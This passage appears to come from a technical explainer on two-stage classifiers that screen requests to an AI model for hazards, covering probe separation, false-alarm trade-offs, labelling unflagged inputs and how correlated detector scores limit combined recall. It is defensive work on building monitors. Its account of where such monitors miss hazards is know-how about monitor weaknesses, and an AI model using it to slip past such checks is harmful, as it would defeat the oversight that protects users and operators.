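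Amplification that improves separation could still be worthwhile. If it raised the first stage's d′ from 3.3 to 3.8, recall at a 5% false alarm rate would rise from 95% to 98.4%. Without steering, the same recall would require a 12.6% false alarm rate. The second stage would then examine about 126,000 requests instead of 50,000, and final false alarms would rise from 500 to about 1,260. An operator can weigh that extra work against the effort of finding and testing a steering direction.

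More labels may also improve the first stage. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, 32 labelled examples from the intended setting raised the average AUROC of probes from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. Second checks produce such labels, but only for inputs the first stage flagged, so someone also needs to label a sample of the unflagged inputs.

Lowering the first threshold or making the first stage more sensitive cannot recover hazards that the second stage also misses. Combining the two scores, as Anthropic's system does, works better because a high score from one detector can make up for a low score from the other. This helps less when both detectors give low scores to the same hazards. The table applies the earlier formula for combining two scores to the detectors in the worked example, assuming both run on every request.

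| Correlation between the scores within each class | Recall at a 0.05% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 65% |
| Second stage alone | 62% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the combination catches only three more hazards in a hundred than the second stage alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this kind of correlation on recorded attacks. The scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier reduced misses more than combining the two classifiers. They chose the weights for combining the scores using the same attacks they tested on, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier.
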